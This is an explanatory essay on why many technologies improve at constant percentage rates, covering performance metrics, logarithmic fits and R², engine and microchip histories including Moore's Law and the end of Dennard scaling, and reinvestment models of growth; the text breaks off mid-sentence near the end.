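# Exponential improvement in technology and the reinvestment model

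## How improvement in a technology is measured

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published measurements for 30 technologies, including combustion engines, hybrid corn, light bulbs, solar panels, hard disks and genome sequencing. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, where growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line, the record of each technology lies fairly close to one. The rates differ greatly. At the measured pace, the yield of hybrid corn would take about 58 years to double, while the transmission capacity that a dollar buys in optical fibre doubled about once a year.

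Researchers disagree about why such different things should follow the same kind of curve. The MIT researcher Jessika Trancik remarked in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* that there are many proposals for predicting the pace of technology but little data to test them. Measurement is part of the difficulty, because the shape of a curve depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis.

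### Performance metrics

A performance metric is a measured quantity that engineers try to raise. Raw output is a poor metric because it mixes growth in size with technical progress. A bigger engine, for example, can produce more power without being better designed. Researchers therefore prefer to divide output by something the user has to give up for it, such as space, weight or money. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) measured batteries in watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar, and engines and motors in watts per litre, per kilogram and per dollar, with prices in 2005 dollars to remove the effect of inflation. Watts per kilogram is the power-to-weight ratio, which is especially important in aircraft.

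An engine design can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for each characteristic, such as power, lightness, cheapness and fuel economy. The designs that engineers of a given year can only just build form what *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (2018) describes as a trade-off surface. A designer who stays on the surface can gain on one axis only by losing on another, for example with a lighter engine that costs more. Progress moves the whole surface outward, and a ratio such as watts per kilogram measures that movement in only one direction. Koh and Magee found that the power a dollar buys in an engine had hardly risen in 60 years, and they suggested fuel economy, noise and emission controls as possible reasons. If they are right, buyers did get better engines, but in ways that watts per dollar does not measure.

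A ratio such as capacity per dollar can still depend on size. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) gives the example of a reaction vessel such as a blast furnace, whose capacity grows with its volume while its cost grows mainly with its surface area. Doubling every dimension multiplies capacity by eight but cost by only about four, so capacity per dollar about doubles without any new idea.

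Some published metrics are not ratios of this kind. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the metric for aircraft is passengers times miles per hour, so a larger aeroplane at the same speed counts as a better one. The metric for industrial 3D printers, by contrast, is printing speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. When a metric multiplies several quantities, their improvements compound. If three factors each improve by 5% a year, their product improves by almost 16% a year. A ranking of technologies by speed of improvement therefore partly reflects how many quantities each metric combines.

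### Constant percentage growth and the logarithmic plot

Exponential improvement is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, write it in the standard form

Q(t) = Q₀ · exp(k(t − t₀)),

where Q is the performance metric, Q₀ its value at a starting date t₀, and k the rate. The constant k is not quite the annual percentage. Performance grows each year by a factor of exp(k), so the annual gain is exp(k) − 1. At 5% the two hardly differ. For optical fibre, where k is 0.651, the annual gain is about 92%.

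The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. For a yearly gain of g, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Koh and Magee report rates of 5.3% a year for the power-to-weight ratio of engines and motors and 36.8% a year for calculations per second. If these rates compound annually, the power-to-weight ratio doubles in about 13.4 years and calculations per second in about 2.2. (If the published figures are values of k, the continuous growth rate, the doubling times are 13.1 and 1.9 years.) Compounded annually for a century, 5.3% growth multiplies performance by about 175, and 36.8% growth multiplies it by about 40 trillion.

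An ordinary graph can't show a range like that clearly. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and a quantity that grows by a constant percentage follows a straight line. Koh and Magee note that on ordinary axes all the progress in energy storage seems to have come since about 1970, whereas a logarithmic plot of the same data shows clear progress well before that. A logarithmic scale can also mislead, because it makes differences between the data and the trend line look small. On a plot that covers ten powers of ten, a point that misses the line by a factor of two is only 3% of the plot's height away from it.

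### Which device to plot

A technology exists in many versions at any given time. The diesel engine of a very large container ship delivers about 30 watts per kilogram, while BMW's 1986 Formula One engine delivered nearly 9,000. The ship engine's figure is low because its buyers care about things other than weight. An average over all engines in use would depend on how many ships and racing cars people bought and how long they kept them, so it could fall even in a year when engineering advanced.

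Studies of long-run improvement mostly avoid this by following the best device of each date. Koh and Magee plot the highest value in each period, while Triulzi and Magee fit their lines only to devices that beat everything before them. The resulting line spans successive products, such as lead-acid and then lithium batteries, or alternating-current and then high-voltage direct-current power lines. Singh and colleagues stress that their constant rates apply to a whole technology, meaning this succession of products. A single generation may well follow an S-curve, improving almost exponentially at first and then leveling off as it nears a limit, while its successor sets new records.

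A list of record-breakers can only rise, and years without progress leave a gap between two points where a full list would have a flat stretch. Such a list shows how fast the frontier moved but very little about what most people were using. Which technology holds the record also depends on the metric. In Koh and Magee's data, which end in 2005, lithium batteries stored the most energy per kilogram, but no other battery had overtaken lead-acid in energy per dollar.

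A technology can improve faster than another and still perform worse. Koh and Magee estimated that the energy capacitors store per kilogram grew 14.8% a year, against 2.8% for batteries, but capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much. At those rates, capacitors would take about 40 more years to catch up.

### Fitting the line, and what R² measures

To estimate k, researchers take the logarithm of every data point and find the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of the line is the estimate. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for:

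R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the mean).

An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the fitted line. Across Triulzi and Magee's 30 technologies, R² ranges from 0.73 for superconductors to 0.99 for fuel cells and camera sensors. These values are high, but some are based on few data points, such as the fuel-cell series, which has five.

A high R² does not establish that a curve is exponential. Koh and Magee compared exponential fits with straight-line fits on ordinary axes. For power per kilogram, R² was 0.88 for the exponential and 0.68 for the straight line, and for the transmission of electric power over distance it was 0.93 and 0.18. They add that the comparison is problematic because the equations have different forms. The exponential fit's R² is a share of the variation in logarithms, while the straight-line fit's is a share of the variation in the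 raw values. A line can also fit a gently bending curve very well. Koh and Magee's exponential fits for information technology have R² values between 0.88 and 0.95. But *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which uses metrics that Koh and Magee had proposed, concludes that all of these metrics improved faster than exponentially over a long enough span.

R² also does not identify a cause. Statisticians have long known that series which drift over time can produce a high R² without any real relationship. Nelson and Kang's *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* examines random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Regressing walks with no trend on time still gave an R² of about 0.44, however long the series. Granger's *Spurious Regressions* (2018) describes how two independent variables will seem related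 if each stays close to its own previous value. Technology behaves much like this, because engineers start from last year's best design. Singh and colleagues, following earlier statistical work by Farmer and Lafond, treat long-term performance as a random walk around an exponential.

The measured R² values are well above 0.44, and many of the series rise by large factors, so random drift is a weak explanation of the record as a whole. Identifying the cause of improvement is harder, because many other things grew over the same decades. Suppose that a technology's performance grows exponentially with k = 0.06 and its cumulative production with k = 0.12. Performance then equals the square root of production, up to a constant, and a plot of one against the other has an R² of exactly 1. A plot against research spending would fit equally well if that also grew exponentially, and so would a plot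 against time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires cases in which the candidate causes grew at uneven rates or stopped growing.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, examined trends in 28 technologies. They judged R² alone insufficient for screening the trends, so they also required acceptable confidence intervals. All 28 technologies passed when the explanatory variable was time, but fewer than half passed when it was the number of patents. This counts against using patent counts as a proxy for whatever drives improvement, but it does not show that time itself drives improvement.

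### How the metric shapes the curve

The same history can look exponential, linear, stalled or explosive, depending on which measure is used and how it is plotted. Computations per dollar and dollars per computation are reciprocals, so if the first grows exponentially, the second shrinks exponentially. On a logarithmic scale the two lines mirror each other, but on ordinary axes the first shoots upward while the second falls towards zero and seems to have stopped. When a trend is not exponential, its reciprocal can follow a different kind of curve. If a device's cost falls from $100 by $10 a year while its performance stays the same, performance per dollar doubles in five years, again in the next two and a half, and again in the next one and a quarter. The linear fall in cost is faster-than-exponential growth in performance per dollar, because the percentage growth rate itself rises.

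Taking the logarithm of a measure turns exponential growth into linear growth. Decibels, for example, are a logarithmic unit, so a 36.8% annual increase in signal power adds about 1.4 decibels each year. Raising a measure to a power changes the rate of growth, but the growth remains exponential. If a chipmaker halves the length and width of every component, four times as many fit in the same area, so the exponential rate for components per unit of area is twice the rate for components per unit of length.

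Percentages with a ceiling are the most problematic measures of improvement. The efficiency of an engine is the share of the fuel's energy that it turns into work, and it cannot exceed 100%. Koh and Magee fitted an exponential to the efficiency of engines and found growth of 1.3% a year with an R² of 0.95, as good a fit as most in their study. Engines improved faster, by 4.5% to 5.6% a year, when measured by power per kilogram or per litre. The efficiency trend cannot last, because modern combined-cycle power plants, which are built around a gas turbine, already exceed 60% according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. At 1.3% a year, a plant at 60% would reach 100% in about 40 years, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Power per kilogram has no such obvious ceiling, so engines might seem to be growing steadily by that measure even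 when their efficiency is close to its limit.

The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of metric matters in practice. Singh and colleagues report that k is about the same for different metrics within one technology. Koh and Magee's data on power lines do not fit this finding well. The lines improved by 13.2% a year in watts times kilometres but by only 4.3% in watts times kilometres per unit of construction cost, though Koh and Magee call their cost estimates unreliable. They defend using ratios because a better ratio of output to input makes more valuable products possible. That is a reasonable argument for using watts per kilogram rather than watts, but it does not make the exponential a property of the technology independent of the metric. Any explanation of the straight lines has to cover why they are straight in these units.

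### Three explanations

In the reinvestment model, people use each gain in a technology to help produce the next, so yearly improvement is a constant fraction of the level already reached (dQ/dt = iQ), like savings growing at a fixed rate of interest. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) includes the same relation. A second explanation is that costs fall as producers gain experience and as designers try changes and keep those that help. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models this search mathematically. A third explanation is growing research effort. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) traces this explanation to earlier writers such as Foster, who considered spending on research and development the main variable behind improvement.

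## The record for engines and computer chips

Koh and Magee's data on engines and on computing each cover more than a century, long enough for one kind of machine to replace another. Over that time the power-to-weight ratio of engines grew by about 5% a year and calculations per second by about 37%. An exponential fits both series well, but the fits don't show when a particular machine or measure stopped improving.

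### A century of engine data

Koh and Magee's figures for engines and electric motors run from 1881 to 2002. They built their energy database from books, journals and government reports, and gave most weight to figures that they found in more than one place. Their estimate of 5.3% a year for power per kilogram has a margin of 0.9 percentage points either way, and their estimate for power per litre is 4.6%, give or take 0.3. (These are 95% confidence intervals.)

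Because growth compounds, an uncertainty of 0.9 percentage points in the annual rate makes a large difference over 121 years. Growth of 5.3% a year multiplies power per kilogram by about 520, while 4.4% multiplies it by about 180 and 6.2% by about 1,450. The total gain implied by the trend line is therefore uncertain by a factor of eight, even though the line has an R² of 0.88.

The published tables also seem to swap the labels for power per kilogram and power per litre. Where Koh and Magee pool engines with electric motors, power per kilogram is the noisier series, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.98 for power per litre. But power per litre is noisier in their separate list for engines (5.6% a year, R² 0.81) than power per kilogram (4.5%, R² 0.98). Triulzi and Magee later gave a rate of 0.057 and an R² of 0.82 for combustion engines in watts per kilogram, which is close to the noisier engine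 series, so the mistake is probably in the separate list. Whichever label is right, the power-to-weight ratio of engines doubled about every 13 to 16 years.

Power per dollar is harder to interpret. Koh and Magee report growth of 6.4% a year between 1896 and 2002, which is faster than for power per kilogram or per litre and would amount to a 700-fold gain. But they also write that it improved little over the whole period and very little in the last 60 years. Of the 14 energy and information metrics they studied, it was the only one that clearly seemed to be leveling off. An exponential still fitted it better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.74 against 0.64, so a fit of that quality evidently does not rule out a long stall.

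Koh and Magee compared the exponential only with a straight line, which they put at a disadvantage by requiring it to stay above zero in 1850. Without this requirement, the line would have followed only the steep recent points. They conclude that S-curves are inconsistent with their results, but they did not fit one. Their conclusion is stronger than their test allows, because an exponential would fit data from the early part of an S-curve about as well as an S-curve would.

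Magee reported an S-curve fit for one technology, computer chips, using Moore's original data. The curve levels off below 10,000 components per chip, but chips had reached about a billion by the time of Magee's talk in 2008. This is good evidence against using early data to predict where a technology will stop improving, but weak evidence that chips have no limit, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also have fitted the early data.

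### From piston engines to gas turbines

The trend line for engines combines several kinds of machine. Magee's chart of power per litre includes car engines, aircraft piston engines, aircraft gas turbines and electric motors. Koh and Magee trace the efficiency of steam engines, which are older than any of these, back to 1700, when it was below 1%. But their power-to-weight data begin only in 1881, before anyone was flying aeroplanes. Aircraft designers will pay far more for a light engine than factory owners will, so part of the later rise in watts per kilogram probably reflects new customers as well as better engineering.

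McCutcheon's *OX-5s to Turbo-Compounds* illustrates progress within one type of engine, the aircraft piston engine, by comparing two American models. The Curtiss OX-5, mass-produced during the First World War, weighed 390 pounds and delivered 90 horsepower, or about 380 watts per kilogram. The Wright R-3350, which powered the B-29 bomber and then the airliners of the 1950s, weighed 3,670 pounds and delivered up to 3,700 horsepower, or about 1,660 watts per kilogram. Power per kilogram therefore rose 4.4-fold in roughly 35 years, a little over 4% a year. The OX-5 was already behind the best engines of its day, so the best engines must have improved somewhat more slowly than this.

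The engines also improved in ways that watts per kilogram does not measure. The OX-5 regularly failed after 30 hours, while airlines often ran the R-3350 for 3,000 hours between overhauls. Fuel use per horsepower-hour fell by 28%.

Much of the extra power that appears in the data as progress in engines came from better fuel, developed outside the engine industry by chemists and oil refiners. Early petrol burned explosively if compressed too much, which limited the power engineers could get from a cylinder. In the late 1920s they learned that adding tetraethyl lead largely prevented this. According to McCutcheon, better fuels allowed higher compression and stronger supercharging (pumping extra air and fuel into the cylinders), which doubled or trebled engine power. In the Second World War, Allied fighter engines of about 28 litres matched German ones of about 43 litres, almost entirely because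 the Allies had better petrol.

McCutcheon judged that the aircraft piston engine had reached its peak by 1955. Cylinders producing more than about 200 horsepower were impractical, as were engines with more than about 28 cylinders. The largest engines already needed many hours of maintenance for every hour of flight. Gas turbines, developed in the 1930s and 1940s, had meanwhile overtaken piston engines in power per kilogram and per litre. Koh and Magee saw no break in the overall trend at the changeover.

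Piston engines may have leveled off partly because engineers had moved to jets, and not only because the design was reaching its limits. McCutcheon writes that the major manufacturers began moving their engineers from piston engines to jets around 1945, ten years before the piston engine's peak. Koh and Magee acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a technology that levels off and so prompts people to develop a successor from one that levels off because a successor has arrived. The limits on cylinder size and number suggest that piston engines would have slowed anyway, though perhaps later. In either case, engines kept improving exponentially only because a better type became available in time, and the fitted curve does not explain why it did.

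### Moore's Law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on chips from the previous six years. The points lay roughly on a straight line on logarithmic paper, with the number doubling every year. Moore extended the line for another decade, from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, and the industry's chips followed it. In 1975, with more data, he revised the doubling time to two years.

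Many people quote 18 months instead. This figure came from Moore's colleague David House, who was describing the speed of chips rather than the number of components. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, applies 18 months to components and gives the growth rate as 46% a year, which is the continuous rate k and equals a gain of 59% from one year to the next. Triulzi and Magee's data partly support both doubling times. The number of transistors on a processor doubled about every 23 months between 1972 and 2006, while the number on a memory chip doubled about every 19 months between 1959 and 2007. These are counts per chip, so they rise when manufacturers make larger chips as well as when they make smaller transistors.

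Chipmakers used Moore's Law as a design target, and SEMATECH, an industry consortium, used it for planning, so some writers regard it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Koh and Magee object that calculations per second were growing exponentially long before chips existed, and that many other technologies also improved exponentially without anyone having predicted it. Magee counts a ten-million-fold improvement in computing before Moore's forecast. He also asks whether predicting in 1965 that batteries would improve by 35% a year could have given us a hand-sized car battery with a 300-mile range.

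These are good reasons to think that exponential growth does not need a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that such a prophecy cannot produce an arbitrary growth rate. But it could still have had a smaller effect, since a shared timetable may have helped chipmakers and their equipment suppliers keep pace with one another after 1965.

### The end of free speed

For about 30 years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, designers reduce their length and width to about 0.7 of the previous size. Suppose that they reduce the voltage V in the same proportion. The capacitance C, which determines how much charge each switch has to move, also falls to about 0.7, and the switching frequency f can rise by a factor of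 about 1.4. Power per transistor is proportional to C · V² · f, so it changes by

0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. The chip also runs about 40% faster.

This stopped working around 2005. Very small transistors leak some current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leakage harder to control. Once designers could no longer keep reducing the voltage, raising the frequency produced more heat than they could affordably remove. The clock frequency of personal computers had risen from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, or 37% a year. It then leveled off at around 3.5 gigahertz.

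Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. This helps only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. The number of transistors kept rising, but the speed of a single processor no longer rose with it. Before this break, people could apply "Moore's Law" loosely to components, clock frequency or computing speed and be roughly right, but afterwards the choice of metric made a large difference.

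Improvement in the energy efficiency of computing slowed as well. In 2010 the researcher Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had been about 2.6 years since 2000. The annual gain had dropped from about 55% to about 31%. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives an 80-fold improvement and the later rate a 14-fold one.

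Koomey's original data ran to 2009, so they already included most of a decade of slower growth. A single exponential still fit them with an R² above 0.98. The data covered more than 60 years and many powers of ten, so a change of pace in the last few years had almost no effect on the R². Anyone who used the long-run rate to plan for the 2010s would have expected several times more improvement than the later trend produced.

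Some product lines improved faster than average. AMD reported that the efficiency of its mobile processors rose 31.7-fold between 2014 and 2020, doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the company's data and confirmed that AMD had beaten its target of a 25-fold gain. He attributed the result to better design and a strong focus on energy efficiency. A single company's best-performing line is a poor measure of the industry, but the case shows that designers still had other ways to save energy after Dennard's method ended.

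Koh and Magee's series for calculations per second ends in 2004, so their figure of 36.8% a year covers the long change from mechanical calculators to chips but very little of the period after clock frequencies stopped rising.

### How typical chips are

Chips improve much faster than most technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the rates that Magee's group measured for 28 technologies. They range from 3.1% a year for electric motors to 65.1% for optical fibre, with a median of about 15%. Processors, at 36.3%, are in the top quarter. The table gives examples from Triulzi and Magee, who added hybrid corn and magnetic materials to the original 28. The doubling times are calculated from k.

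| Technology | Metric | Period of data | k | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 58 |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 22 |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2005 | 0.057 | 12 |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 10 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 7 |
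| Aircraft | Passengers × miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 0.122 | 6 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 2.4 |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 1.9 |
| Optical fibre | Capacity × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 1.1 |

Most of the fastest-improving technologies are information technologies. Koh and Magee had already found improvement rates of 19% to 37% a year for information technology and 3% to 13% for energy technology. They think information technology improves faster because engineers can improve the parts of an information system more independently of one another than the parts of an energy system.

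The 28 technologies are not a random sample. Triulzi and Magee explain that the group looked for long series of measurements in reputable sources, for as many technologies as they could find. Long series exist only where somebody kept records, and people have more reason to keep records of something that changes quickly. Koh and Magee had more trouble finding measures of progress for energy than for information technology, and suggested that slow progress was the cause. Magee notes that Moore saw a tenfold improvement in about three and a half years, while an engineer who worked on batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about 40 years to see as much. Moore could notice his trend while it was happening, and other people had good reason to start collecting data on it.

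The data also cover different periods. The optical-fibre data cover only 14 years, and a rate of 65% over such a short time could be the steep early part of an S-curve. The aircraft data stop in 1975. Because the fits use only record-breaking devices, a technology that stops setting records adds no new points to its series, and its estimated rate stays as high as before. The sample is therefore a better guide to how fast technologies improve while they are improving than to how long the improvement lasts.

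Singh and colleagues tried to avoid the selection problem by assigning all US patents to 1,757 technologies and estimating a rate for each. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2020) reports that more than 60% of these technologies had estimated rates below 12.5% a year. Only about a third of the 28 measured technologies are that slow, so the measured sample does seem to overrepresent fast ones.

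However, the patent-based rates are much less certain than the measured ones. They come from a statistical model that predicts a technology's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. In Triulzi and Magee's comparison, the model's estimate is four times the measured rate for hybrid corn, three times the measured rate for electronic computation, and less than half the measured rate for genome sequencing. Changes in patenting can also distort the estimates. Barry and colleagues found that patent-based predictions for corn agreed with field trials only when they left out patents filed from 2008 onwards, because patenting practices changed that year. Errors of this size matter less for the overall distribution than for any one technology, provided that they are not all in the same direction.

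In IEEE Spectrum, Smil warns against generalising from chips. He argues that their success has given people unrealistic expectations of technologies that modern life depends on more heavily, such as those for food, energy and transport. American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950. The fuel economy of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Smil concludes that most gains outside microchips are between 1.5% and 3% a year, about a tenth of the rate for chips.

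The corn figure agrees with Barry and colleagues, who estimated 1.2% to 2.4% a year from patents and field trials. But Smil's examples are a selection as well, and many of them are efficiencies, which have physical limits. For example, Smil measures indoor lighting in lumens (a unit of visible light) per watt and finds growth of 2.6% a year since 1881, while Triulzi and Magee measure LEDs in lumens per lamp and find 36%. Building a more powerful lamp raises lumens per lamp but not lumens per watt. Batteries, wind turbines and solar panels, at 7% to 10% a year in the measured sample, are also well above Smil's range. Smil is right that chips are a bad guide to technology in general, but 1.5% to 3% is too low for much of the energy sector.

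His most striking example is the speed of travel between continents. It rose from about 35 kilometres per hour for the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 for the Boeing 707 in 1958, an average of 5.6% a year, about as fast as engines gained power per kilogram. Airliners have hardly become faster since. If the trend had continued until 2014, they would have flown at nearly 19,000 kilometres per hour.

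## The case for reinvestment at a constant interest rate

Airliner speed grew by a fairly steady percentage for half a century and then stopped growing. Savings can follow the same pattern, growing exponentially while the owner reinvests the interest and no longer growing once he spends all the interest. The reinvestment model applies this arithmetic to technology. People use what a technology yields to improve it, and the improved technology yields more.

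### Compound interest

Let Q be a stock that yields a return of y a year on each unit, so that the total return is yQ. If the owner puts back a share s of this return, the stock grows at the rate

dQ/dt = s · y · Q = iQ,

where i = sy is the interest rate. As long as s and y stay constant, the solution is Q(t) = Q₀ · exp(it). The interest rate i is therefore the same number as the growth constant k.

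Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gives a worked example in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Someone owns $100,000 of bonds that pay 5% a year and reinvests 80% of the payments. Since 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, the holding grows by 4% a year and doubles in just under 18 years. After 50 years it is worth about $711,000. With full reinvestment it would be worth about $1.15 million, and with none it would still be worth $100,000.

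Investing to earn more does not always produce exponential growth. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man with a salary of $100,000 buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. His income rises once, to $100,500. If he bought another $100 bond every year and spent the payments, his income would grow linearly, by $5 a year. Yudkowsky's test for a strong feedback loop is to ask what would happen if the man unexpectedly received $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds a year regardless, the money will not increase his earning power in the long run. If he invests half of whatever he receives, he will earn more from then on and put part of the extra earnings into further bonds.

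Growth at a constant interest rate has a constant doubling time, so it is not an explosion, however high the rate. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, illustrates this with a savings account that pays 1%.

The owner of a bond reinvests the interest, but what is reinvested in a technology is less obvious. It could be knowledge, performance or money, and the evidence for each is different.

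### Reinvesting knowledge

Koh and Magee attribute their exponential trends to the accumulation of knowledge. Engineers improving a machine can use all the techniques, methods and scientific laws that earlier people worked out. What they learn adds to the stock of knowledge available to the next engineers. Koh and Magee expect the size of each improvement to grow with this stock, so that technology improves by a constant percentage each year.

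Koh and Magee acknowledge that this requires a further and "more arguable" assumption, that people keep making the effort to turn new knowledge into better products. They think competition ensures this, provided that raising the performance metric brings a firm new revenue or a larger market share. They also assume that a new type of machine draws on the same stock of knowledge as the type it replaces. If it did not, the rate of improvement might change abruptly when the new type took over. The engine data show no such break between piston engines and gas turbines, which fits the assumption.

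The weak step is from more knowledge to proportionally larger improvements. Engineers with twice as much knowledge have more to work with, but their next improvement need not be twice as large. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee try to derive the proportionality from the way inventors combine ideas. Their model has a pool of N ideas. In each time step, every idea gets on average one chance to combine with another, which makes N/2 attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability P and adds a new idea to the pool, so

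N(t + 1) = N(t) · (1 + P/2).

If P is 0.25, the pool grows by 12.5% per step. This is the reinvestment equation in discrete form, with P/2 as the interest rate.

Basnet and Magee get exponential growth because they assume that the number of attempts per step grows in proportion to the pool of ideas. A pool of 10 ideas requires 5 attempts per step, while a pool of 10,000 requires 5,000, so either inventors do a thousand times as much work or each attempt becomes a thousand times easier. If inventors made the same number of attempts in every step, the pool would grow linearly. If they tried every possible pair of ideas, the number of attempts would grow roughly as N², where N is the number of ideas, and the pool would grow faster than exponentially.

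In a second version of Basnet and Magee's model, a combination can use each basic idea only once, so n basic ideas allow at most 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Five basic ideas allow 31, and twenty allow more than a million. The pool grows exponentially until inventors have used every combination, then stops growing until science supplies a new basic idea. When they started a simulation with five basic ideas and made new ones slow to arrive, the pool stalled repeatedly, and its average growth rate was 0.04 per step instead of about 0.12. An exponential still fitted these runs with an R² of 0.94.

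### Reinvesting performance

A second possibility is that better machines help people build better machines. Kurzweil (2004), in *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?*, describes evolution, in which he includes technology, as a process where the more capable methods from one stage help to create the next. He puts this into equations for computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

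V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially at an interest rate of c₁c₂. Kurzweil regards this as a first approximation and then adds exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes growth faster than exponential.

His second assumption is strong, because it means that people with computers twice as powerful learn twice as fast how to build better ones. Yudkowsky examines this idea by asking what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, ten years old when he was writing. With a doubling time of 18 months, those machines would be about a hundred times less powerful. If progress were proportional to computing power, chips would gain only about as many transistors per year as they did in 1998. Yudkowsky guesses that the doubling time would instead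 rise from 18 months to about 19, so that a hundredfold difference in the engineers' computers would change the pace of progress by about 5%. He suspects that Intel spends little on computing compared with salaries and factories, and that other things limit how fast its researchers work.

A reader objected that chips had become too complex to design without computers, and that 1998 machines could never simulate them. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together for a small part of its income, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He did not work at Intel and offered his figures as guesses. But even if the reader was right that chip designers need computers, it doesn't follow that computers twice as fast would make them twice as productive, as Kurzweil's equation requires.

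For engines, this kind of feedback is weaker still. A lighter aircraft engine does little to help its designers make the next one lighter. The designers did benefit from better tools and materials, but many of these, like the improved petrol, came from other industries. *Why is Moore's Law Exponential?* (Vepstas, 2003) describes something similar in chipmaking, where the machines that print circuits improve partly because suppliers provide stronger motors, more precise screws and better-moulded plastic parts. The idea that better tools build better tools is therefore more plausible for technology as a whole than for a single kind of machine. If this idea is right, the power-to-weight ratio of engines grew because tools in general were improving, and the ratio had little effect on its own later growth.

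New gains also build on old ones in a simpler way. Many improvements add a certain percentage to what the machine could already do. A change that raises power by 1% would have added 0.9 horsepower to the Curtiss OX-5 and 37 horsepower to the most powerful Wright R-3350. Since designers start from the latest engine, equal percentages give larger and larger steps. Improvement is then proportional to the level already reached, even if a better engine doesn't help anyone invent anything.

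### Reinvesting money

Firms can also reinvest money. Sales of one generation of chips pay for the research and factories behind the next. This investment has to grow because every generation needs more precise equipment. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises by 19% a year. If chips don't become more expensive, chipmakers have to sell many more of them to pay for the factory.

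Suppose a chipmaker spends 15% of its sales on research and development, and its sales must grow 19% a year to keep up with the cost of factories. Each dollar of research then has to add about $1.27 to annual sales. If the company halved the share to 7.5% and each dollar remained as productive, sales would grow about 9.5% a year.

In this version, revenue compounds, and performance can grow at a different rate. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years and the cost of a factory doubles every four, then over 20 years components increase about 1,000-fold and factory costs 32-fold. If revenue keeps pace with factory costs, the number of components grows as the square of revenue. Both follow the reinvestment equation, but i is twice as high for components. The factor of two depends on how much smaller engineers can make a transistor with more expensive equipment. That is a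 matter of physics and engineering, and the financial side of the model doesn't explain it.

The money version also depends on customers, because better chips pay for their successors only if buyers spend more on chips in total. That spending can't grow 19% a year indefinitely. At that rate, an industry that started at 1% of an economy growing 3% a year would be as large as the entire economy in about 32 years. Chipmakers can put off the problem by building fewer factories and sharing them among more customers. But eventually their revenue has to grow more slowly, and if revenue drives improvement, chips will improve more slowly too.

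Money to improve engines could come from sources other than earlier engine sales. Air forces needed engines for bombers such as the B-29, and their budgets depended on war and politics. Such spending can produce large improvements, but there is no reason for it to rise in proportion to the power-to-weight ratio already achieved.

### Interest rates for engines and chips

The interest rate i in the model is the measured growth constant, which is 0.057 for the power-to-weight ratio of combustion engines and 0.363 for the number of transistors on a processor. When Koh and Magee fitted exponentials to engines and to computing, they were in effect estimating an interest rate for each.

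Such a fit gives only the product of the share reinvested, s, and the yield, y. If engine builders reinvest everything their engines yield, the yield is 5.7% a year, and if they reinvest a tenth, it is 57%. For processors the corresponding yields are 36.3% and 363%. For each technology, both combinations fit the data equally well. The interest rate only summarizes past growth until someone measures the share or the yield separately.

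The model therefore doesn't explain why chips should earn six times as much interest as engines. Basnet and Magee offer an explanation based on the yield. In their model all technologies draw on the same pool of ideas, but some gain more from it than others:

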